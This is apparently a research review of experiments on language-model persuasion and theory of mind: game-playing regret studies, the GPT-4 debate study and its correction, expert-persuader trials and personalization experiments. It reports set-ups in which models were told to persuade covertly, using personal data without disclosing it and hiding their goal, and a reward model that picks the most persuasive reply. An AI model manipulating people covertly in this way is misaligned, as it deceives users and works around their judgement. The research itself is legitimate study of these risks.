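# Personalized persuasion and strategic deception by language models in live interaction

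## Predicting a partner versus acting on the prediction

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to produce text from huge collections of existing text. People talk with them about politics, purchases and personal problems, and developers use them to negotiate and work with other programs. The model's partner is whoever it interacts with, human or machine, friendly or hostile. The partner responds to what the model says, and the model can mislead the partner or try to change its mind.

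Some experiments have a model argue with people and measure how much those people's views change, often after giving the model personal details such as age or political party so that it can tailor its arguments (personalization). Others have models play games that reward lying or bluffing, such as bargaining games, the board game Diplomacy, and hidden-role games like Werewolf, in which a secret minority must pass as ordinary players. In both kinds of experiment, researchers often take success as a sign that the model understands its particular partner. They may be right, but supporting that conclusion requires explaining what it means to understand a partner and how a model might succeed without doing so.

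### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, lies and bluffs

*Persuasion* is an attempt by one person, the persuader, to change the view or choice of another, the target, by communicating with them. For example, a friend might list the reasons for taking the train instead of driving. *Manipulation* is influence that works around the target's judgement, usually by exploiting a weakness. A furniture salesman is manipulating a customer if he notices that the customer is ashamed of being short of money and keeps bringing it up until the customer buys a more expensive sofa, though everything he says may be true. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

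*Deception* means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief in a partner to gain from it. Someone selling a car can deceive a buyer without saying anything false, for example by mentioning last month's service but not the crack that the mechanic found. A *lie* is narrower because it requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. The same seller would be lying if they said that the car had never been in an accident, knowing that it had. A *bluff* is a move or statement that represents one's position as stronger than it is. A tenant with nowhere else to go is bluffing if they threaten to leave unless the landlord lowers the rent. A poker player can bluff without saying anything false, by raising on a weak hand.

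Few of these acts obviously require insight into a particular person. The car seller can tell every visitor the same lie and still sell the car, and in some card games a player can compute the optimal rate of bluffing without knowing anything about the opponent. The furniture salesman, however, had to notice something about his customer.

### Two kinds of theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to understand or predict others through what they believe, know and want *theory of mind*. In the classic test, children hear a story in which Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi still believes the chocolate is there. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports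 that in the original 1983 experiment, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the next age group and 86% of the oldest children.

Language models began to pass such tests around the time of GPT-3.5. Critics replied that the stories and their answers are all over the internet, and that small changes to a story, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, sharply lowered the scores. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raised a different objection, which would stand even if the stories were new and the answers robust. We assume that a person who can predict what someone will do will use the prediction when choosing their own move. We can't assume this of a language model, so a test of prediction alone doesn't show whether the model would act on its predictions, which is what matters in interaction. They therefore separated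 the ability to predict a partner's behavior from the ability to act on the prediction.

*Literal theory of mind* is predicting correctly what another agent will do, believe or want. They measure it as a loss, the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted over $T$ rounds:

$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the partner's actual move in round $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted move, and $D$ is a distance measure. The function $\phi$ describes moves either directly or by the goals, beliefs or emotions behind them. In the experiments, $\phi$ leaves the moves unchanged and $D$ is the percentage of wrong predictions.

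*Functional theory of mind* is choosing one's own actions well in response to the particular partner one faces. The measure is regret, the reward that the model left on the table:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is the reward that the best possible response to this partner earns in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward that the model obtained. Predictions appear nowhere in the second formula.

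### Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who never changes

The argument rests on a simple experiment in which a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time, say Rock. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss -1. The best response is to play Paper every round, which scores 100 points. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses about equally often and ends near 0, so its regret, the shortfall from the best response, is about 1.0 per round.

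For each player, Riemer and colleagues recorded how often it predicted the partner's move, how much it lost per round, and how much it would have lost had it acted rationally on its predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
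| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 correctly predicted its partner's move in more than 90% of rounds but scored about 14 points out of a possible 100. The tabular learner, a small program that keeps a table of how well each move has worked, scored about 92.

Supplying the prediction when the model chose its move did not close the gap. Mixtral lost 0.643 per round even with its own 92%-accurate predictions written into the prompt. Llama-3 70B lost 0.238 when told the move its partner was actually about to make. That was better than the 0.444 it lost when only asked for a move, but nearly three times the tabular learner's loss. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty reasoning over a long record of rounds and payoffs.

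These results are for open models from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence of what later systems can do. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, in the last row of the table, already shows a different pattern. This reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, played slightly better than the tabular learner but predicted much worse. Against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves respond to the model's own, it did very well in a game where both sides gain by coordinating. But it did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lost 0.906 per round at Rock, Paper, Scissors, close to random play. Good prediction and good play can therefore each occur without the other, and doing well against a partner who never reacts does not guarantee doing well against one who does.

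### Does this need a model of a mind?

Regret, as defined here, depends only on what the model earns, and a player can earn the maximum without any internal description of what the partner believes or wants. For example, nobody would say that the tabular learner's table contains an idea of the partner's intentions. A model may even predict well without such a description, by relying on a cue that happens to track what the partner is considering. Riemer and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, agents that build a model of their surroundings and agents that do not can express the same behaviours, so behaviour cannot prove that an agent has such a model. They conclude that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, regardless of the method used.

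Defining the capability by regret is sensible, but low regret doesn't show whether a persuader or a liar succeeded by modelling its partner's mind. *Planning theory of mind*, which persuasion tasks such as MindGames are designed to test, is a stricter standard. It requires planning how to change someone's behaviour using a causal model of their beliefs and desires.

Another objection, from game theory, is that the field already has a standard for good play, the equilibrium strategy, and that theory of mind merely describes how humans happen to behave. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play at random, which protects a player against every possible opponent and is roughly what the early models did. Riemer and colleagues grant that this standard is right for a closed system in which every agent is an AI. But they reply that deployed models mostly meet people, or programs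 that play imperfectly, and that guarding against the worst possible opponent then means forgoing what a model could gain against the actual one.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it is uncomfortable that low regret in a competitive game means exploiting the partner's habits. They accept this and see it as another reason to measure how far models can go. They expect people to welcome adaptation from a collaborator and resent it from an adversary.

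### Why a live partner is a different test

In the Maxi test, the model gets the whole story first and is then asked where Maxi will look, which directs it to the relevant belief. In a live exchange, nobody asks such a question, so the model has to notice for itself that its partner's belief is relevant. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models often fail at this step because they may use what they know about minds only when the context looks like a theory of mind problem.

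A live partner also reacts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that a player in a game is part of the interaction, whereas the reader of a story is a third-party observer. The model's own moves produce much of its evidence about the partner, and if a move succeeds, a partner who is tracking the model can adapt so that it stops working. The partner may also have reasons to hide things. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) builds some of these features into a test with two agents and two similar boxes, one of which holds money. The tested agent's score rises with its partner's in one mode and falls as the partner's rises in the other, so the same skill of shaping a belief is useful for informing the partner in the first mode and misleading it in the second.

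Live tests have weaknesses too. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) notes that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, modelling of the opponent and luck into one number. And in a conversation with a person, nobody knows the best possible response, so $r_t^{*}$ is unavailable. Riemer and colleagues recommend using the reward itself in such cases. A persuasion experiment does roughly this when it reports how far views moved compared with a control group. The result shows that something worked, but not how much better a perfectly adapted persuader would have done.

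### What newer models do

More recent results on the original game largely reverse the earlier ones. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against 15 programs with exploitable patterns, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner; by the end of a game the win rates were similar. The smaller open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as games went on.

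Wang and colleagues then searched automatically for short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The program that best described people kept a simple tally of the opponent's moves. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tallied which move followed which, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. The researchers offer these programs as hypotheses about behaviour and do not claim to have found the real mechanism. If the programs are roughly right, the models' better-than-human adaptation here amounts to keeping more detailed tallies. None of the programs allowed for an opponent who models the player in return.

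Sohail and colleagues found signs of that further step. Players faced computer opponents that reasoned at three depths, and the deepest took into account that the player was trying to predict them. As opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly while GPT-5's rose, and GPT-5 beat the human average at every depth. But the link between correctly reading an opponent's depth and scoring well was weak and not statistically significant in any group, so it is hard to say that reading opponents correctly led to higher scores.

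Models have done much worse at cooperating when each has private information. In *EnactToM* (2026), Juneja, Lu and colleagues placed teams of agents in a simulated household where each agent knows different facts and can send few messages. An agent might open the fridge as required but never tell a teammate who needs to know that it is open. The test includes only tasks that agents can complete when they all know everything, so that failures concern who knows what. None of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, completed any hard task in all three runs, yet they correctly answered 45.0% of direct questions about teammates' knowledge. The task measure is stricter than the question measure, but even when single runs are counted for both, the models completed only about 5% of the hard tasks. However, the hard tasks were generated largely from tasks that current models had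 failed, and on the standard set the gap disappears or reverses for some models. Gemini-Flash, for example, completed 42.5% of runs there and answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real counselling, emotional-support and persuasion dialogues. In one task, the model reads a conversation and identifies a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, it gets only a profile of those mental states and picks which of four continuations fits. GPT-5 scored 93 to 95% on the first task and 15 to 17% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. Most of the 14 models did about as badly on the second task, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 to 87%. Giving Gemini's written reasoning to the much weaker Mistral 24B, with references to the answer options masked, raised Mistral's score from about 6% to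 60%.

Scores below chance suggest that the wrong options, which a model wrote to resemble the right one, misled the models being tested. When Yadav and colleagues replaced these options with unrelated continuations, GPT-5's score rose to between 62 and 95%. The claim that humans find the original task clear is based on only two experts and twenty items. One expert scored 100% and the other scored 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

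The second task, which Yadav and colleagues call functional theory of mind, does not meet the definitions of Riemer and colleagues, because the model forecasts what other people will say next, no partner responds to it, and it has no reward to lose. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) likewise defines its gap as a difference in accuracy between two sets of questions about stories. Such tests show that a model can name a mental state and fail to infer what follows from it, but they do not measure how the model would treat someone it was talking to.

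Correct answers about a partner don't always show that a model has inferred the partner's priorities. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), a model read the same negotiation transcript twice with different private priorities, and its estimate of the partner's priorities shifted by 6.5 points. When its own priorities happened to match the partner's, projecting them gave the right answer. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) reports a similar failure in a coordination game, where models did not set aside their private associations to find an answer that both players would choose.

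Researchers have not settled why a model may fail to act on what it seems to know about a partner. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability to reason about the partner's beliefs, it has the ability but doesn't use it unless prompted, or it represents those beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. The usual evidence for the second is that models play better when told to predict the opponent before each move. Sohail and colleagues saw this in a game between an employee, who works or shirks, and an employer, who may inspect. Yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and those of Gemini 2.0 Flash were worse than chance, and both models still earned far more with the instruction than without it. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gain to improved reasoning about the opponent, and their statistical models of the play support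 this. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation: DeepSeek chose to work in about 1% of rounds without the instruction and about 40% with it, so it at least stopped repeating one move. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a direct test, in which researchers would alter a model's internal representation of a partner's belief during a game and see whether its play changes, but they know of nobody who has done this.

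## Live debates between people and language models

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They also varied whether the opponent had information about the participant. The results support a narrower conclusion than the common claim that they prove GPT-4 can use personal data to persuade. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues corrected the figure on which that claim rested.

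### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the debate platform matched waiting participants with opponents and gave each pair a question about American society or politics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. It assigned sides at random, so many people had to defend a view they did not hold.

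The design had 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. Participants debated either another participant or GPT-4, and their opponent either could or could not see their six survey answers. The debate question came from one of three groups of ten questions, sorted by how strongly people in an earlier survey felt about them. Each condition had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half of the debates were between two people, so there were 900 participants in all. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), includes only 820 participants because 40 of the debates between people had not yet taken place.

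In the first minute, before learning which side they would argue, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's opening and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the participant's details, it was instructed to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing, without mentioning the details or revealing that it had them. The list of details marked political orientation as important.

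To compare people who argued for different sides, Salvi and colleagues converted each rating $A$ into agreement with the opponent's side:

$$\tilde A = \begin{cases} 6-A & \text{if the participant argued for the proposition} \\ A & \text{if the participant argued against it} \end{cases}$$

For example, if someone argued for school uniforms and their score fell from 4 to 3 on the original scale, it rose from 2 to 3 on the new one, a point closer to the opponent.

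### What the 81.2% and the 64.4% mean

The main analysis concerns the odds that a participant finished above a given point on this scale. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The statistical model is

$$\log\frac{P(\tilde A^{\text{post}} > a)}{P(\tilde A^{\text{post}} \le a)} = \alpha_a(\tilde A^{\text{pre}}) + \beta_{\text{condition}}, \qquad a = 1,2,3,4$$

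where $\alpha_a$ depends on the participant's view before the debate and $\beta$ on the kind of opponent. For a human opponent without personal data, $\beta$ is zero. For the others, $e^{\beta}$ is the odds ratio, the factor by which that kind of opponent multiplies the odds.

| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without data | reference | | |
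| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-4 with data differed reliably from a human opponent without data. A rise of 81.2% means an odds ratio of 1.812, which Salvi and colleagues also express as a contest. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with data was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time:

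$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = \frac{1.812}{2.812} = 0.644$$

To see why this works, suppose that 40% of the people who debate a human finish above the middle of the scale. Their odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.208 for those who debate GPT-4, which is a probability of 54.7%. Now pick one person from each group at random. In 32.8% of such pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 finishes above the middle. In 18.1%, only the person who debated a human does. The other 49.1% are ties, so GPT-4 wins 32.8 out of every 50.9 untied pairs, or 64.4%. (The conversion is exact for a single cut-off like this one and approximate when all five points of the scale count.)

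Saying that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" is therefore wrong, because the number is a share of contests, and 50% would mean that the two sides were equally good. Leaving out the condition about ties is also misleading. The science news site Scimex reported in *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, but in the example above GPT-4 wins only about a third of all pairs.

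The 81.2% figure is an increase in odds, not probability. In the example, the probability rises from 40% to 54.7%, a relative increase of only 37%. More importantly, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, because the comparison both replaces the human with GPT-4 and gives GPT-4 the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) makes both mistakes when calculating how many participants its own experiment needed, describing the figure as an increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization".

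### Did the personal data help GPT-4?

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.812/1.219, gives about 1.49, so the odds were about 49% higher with the data. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

That p-value came from a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues give the difference as +48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and p = 0.07. They now say this comparison alone isn't enough to show that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage.

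So the experiment doesn't establish whether the personal data helped. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, and the interval runs from slightly lower odds to more than double. Much larger political experiments have since found that personal data has a small effect on average.

The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. The estimated odds were 49% higher with data for GPT-4 and 16% lower with data for human opponents, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The human opponents also had to read the profile and work out how to use it within the four minutes everyone had for an opening argument, which Salvi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

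In the preprint, people who debated another person without data moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, while those who debated GPT-4 with data moved 0.14 points towards it. The difference of 0.36 points matches a simpler analysis in the published article, which puts it between 0.12 and 0.60. More than half of the difference comes from people moving away from their human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own arguments before seeing any from their opponent. No group skipped the debate, so it's hard to say how far GPT-4 moved people compared with no debate.

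GPT-4 with data had a clear advantage on questions about which people had weak or medium opinions, but not on those about which they had strong ones (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%). This is poor evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion, because each estimate uses only a third of the debates and the overall result of 81.2% is well within the interval. The questions were also sorted oddly, with abortion and the death penalty in the group with the weakest opinions and school uniforms in the group with the strongest.

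Salvi and colleagues also checked whether the human opponents argued badly because they didn't believe what they were saying. When only debates in which the opponent argued for a side that matched their earlier opinion were kept, GPT-4 with data still came out ahead (+122.8%), but the interval was very wide, from +6.2% to +367.3%.

### Differences in the arguments, and whether people noticed the AI

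Salvi and colleagues measured features of the debate texts such as pronouns, emotional tone, readability and analytical language. If GPT-4 was adapting to its partner, its arguments should differ depending on whether it had the partner's details. GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts than the human debaters, who said "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, appealed more to similarity and trust, and wrote longer texts that were easier to read. Some of these differences reflect GPT-4's instructions to write only a sentence or two and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

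GPT-4's texts with and without personal data looked very similar on these measures. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the data may have changed which issues GPT-4 raised but not its style. This is possible, since measures of style would miss such a change. But the difference in persuasion is now uncertain, so there may be little to explain. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of functional theory of mind, because neither the results nor the texts clearly show that GPT-4 became more persuasive by adapting to its opponent.

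Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four. When their opponent was human, they were right 52.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. People who thought they were debating an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a human. Perhaps it is easier to concede a point to a machine, or perhaps people took well-made arguments as a sign that a machine had written them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but such beliefs explain little of the main result. When the analysis controls for them, the odds for GPT-4 with data are still 70.2% higher than for a human opponent.

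### Better human persuaders

The humans in this experiment were ordinary participants who received a flat fee of about three dollars and no bonus for persuading anyone. Beating them is weak evidence of how a model would do against someone skilled or motivated.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with human persuaders. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, while chatting with a persuader who tried to steer them to a particular answer. Participants earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money when participants chose the answer they were pushing. Participants went along with Claude on 67.5% of questions and with the human persuaders on 59.9%. Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for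 the right answer or the wrong one, but its influence faded over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used more skilled opponents. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters read the debates and picked the winners. Llama won 51.2% of its debates and came 6th out of 21 on average score. Unlike in the other studies, Llama was judged by an audience and was not trying to change its opponent's mind.

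In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied skilled, motivated persuaders in live conversations. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, targets discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader by text, usually for about 15 minutes, without knowing whether the persuader was human. They rated their attitude on 0–100 scales before and after, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Across the first two experiments, the AI persuaders moved attitudes 13.9 points more than the control conversations did.

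The first experiment had three groups of human persuaders: ordinary participants, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they practised on live targets and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI still moved attitudes 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have written at key moments. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

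| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message (seconds) | Persuasive effect compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | reference |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, so its normal advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. Hackenburg and colleagues trace this advantage more specifically to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They also tested Liu and colleagues' proposal that models persuade by expressing more conviction. Adjusting for words that signal conviction or hedging did not reduce the AI's advantage.

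The chat platform may have widened the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster. But nobody can compose 294 words in under a second, so a language model would probably keep some advantage in any typed conversation.

These results also bear on whether a persuader needs a model of the target's mind. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on stories, the target's values, or open questions and reflective listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a clean test of whether listening works, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea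 that attention to the individual determined how persuasive a conversation was.

Targets' impressions don't help much in settling this. They rated how well their partner had understood them, and the AI's score fell by 6.8 points when it had to write less and more slowly. These limits don't obviously make a model worse at understanding people, so feeling understood probably depends partly on how much the partner writes.

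### Canvassers and real donations

Competitive debaters mostly practise winning over judges, so they may not be the best people at changing a stranger's mind. In the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, competed for bonuses and received the issues a week in advance. They moved attitudes by 6.9 points compared with the control group, 5.9 points less than the AI did.

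The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Targets received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for this charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain with concrete facts what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts, although a few more people also donated.

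The donations are better evidence than a change on a rating scale because they cost the targets money, though the amounts were small and the targets had only just received the money. The canvassers also had to type, and people who are good at talking to strangers face to face may be much less effective in a chat window.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the targets again. Among the 2,782 respondents from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI only 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, the targets received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the targets gave away.

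All the persuaders were strangers to their targets. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may listen more to someone they know and trust, such as a friend or their doctor, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against such persuaders.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

Unlike the expert study, whose first version appeared half a year later, a December 2025 review of earlier experiments found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The difference, measured as Hedges' $g$ (the gap between two averages in standard deviations), was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*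 (Huang and Wang, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion from 121 experiments on AI communicators more generally, including virtual assistants and robot journalists.

The age of the models probably explains part of the disagreement. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The quality of the human persuaders can't explain the disagreement, because Hackenburg and colleagues used much stronger persuaders than most of the earlier studies did, which should have made the AI look worse.

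The format probably matters too. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, and in five of those seven the messages had fewer than 200 words. One of the studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had people read messages about policies such as a ban on assault weapons, and found that messages by models and by ordinary people had small effects of about the same size. In a test like this, a model gains nothing from being able to write five times as much as a person and send it at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues took that ability away, their AI lost its advantage over coached debaters.

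Hölbling and colleagues' own data cannot confirm or refute this explanation. When they looked at format alone, conversations and single messages did not differ significantly. When they also accounted for model and topic, the effect was about half a standard deviation larger for conversations. But that analysis estimates five effects from 12 data points, and it implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that it may be overfitted.

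An average near zero can also hide real differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between their 12 results reflects such differences and is not due to chance. The debates of Salvi and colleagues supply two of the 12 results, with 300 participants each. Dalmiere and colleagues converted the odds ratio of 1.812 to standard deviations with the formula

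$$d = \ln(1.812) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx 0.33$$

which is far above the average of 0.02. It is also the only one of the 12 comparisons in which the model had personal data, so the meta-analysis can't tell us how much such data adds.

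## Large political experiments that switch personal data on and off

Salvi and colleagues ran too few debates to show whether personal data helped GPT-4. In three much larger experiments, personal data made models only slightly more persuasive in conversations about political issues.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. It reports 76,977 participants, but many people joined more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people.

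### How the experiments worked

The experiments ran on Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. Each target read a policy statement, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Targets answered three questions about it on 0–100 scales and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

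The model was instructed to win the target over to the policy, or to strengthen the support of a target who already agreed, without revealing this goal. It was randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies, and a separate random draw decided whether it received personal data. The experiments are informative about personalization because targets with and without it differed only by chance and talked to the same models.

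### Three ways of using personal data

The simplest method was to put the data in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added each target's starting score and written explanation to the prompt. For example, the model could start the conversation with the information that a target had given net zero a score of 30 out of 100 and was worried about heating bills.

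The second method was fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples so that it imitates them. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models on 9,270 conversations from the first experiment in which people's views had moved further than their background, starting view and the issue would predict. About half of these conversations included personal data. The personal data now also covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the starting view and how much the issue mattered to the person.

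The third method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained GPT-4o for this on 56,283 conversations. They cut each conversation off at every turn and had GPT-4o predict from the part so far how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. In the live experiments, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the target saw only the one with the highest score:

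$$m_t = \arg\max_{m \in C_t} \hat{\Delta}(h_t, m, x)$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of candidates, $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $x$ is the personal data and $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted persuasive effect. The reward model was not given $x$ for half of the targets. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to functional theory of mind, because it chooses each reply by its expected effect on this person. But it doesn't need a description of what the person believes or wants, because it only has to predict the size of the effect.

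The table lists what personal data added under each method. "Researcher-trained" models are open models that Hackenburg and colleagues themselves trained for conversation, and "developer-trained" models are finished products such as GPT-4o.

| Method | Experiment | Models | Gain from personal data (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1, first chat | Researcher-trained | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
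| Prompt only | 1, first chat | Developer-trained | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| Prompt only | 1, second chat | GPT-4o | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Prompt only | 2 | Researcher-trained | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Prompt only | 2 | Developer-trained | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Prompt only | 3 | Developer-trained | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | Researcher-trained | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model | 2 | Researcher-trained | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
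| Fine-tuning and reward model | 2 | Researcher-trained | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Reward model | 2 | Developer-trained | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Reward model | 3 | Developer-trained | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

To combine these results, Hackenburg and colleagues weighted each one by its precision:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\sum_i \hat\delta_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / s_i^2} = 0.43$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the gain in row $i$ and $s_i$ is its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real. It also barely changes, to 0.41, if people who dropped out before the final questions count as not having moved.

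None of the eleven estimates exceeds 1 point, although several of their intervals extend above it. Personal data may have slightly more effect when used through the reward model than through a prompt alone. The four reward-model rows, averaged in the same way, give about 0.67 points, compared with 0.39 for the six prompt-only rows, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

### What 0.43 points is worth

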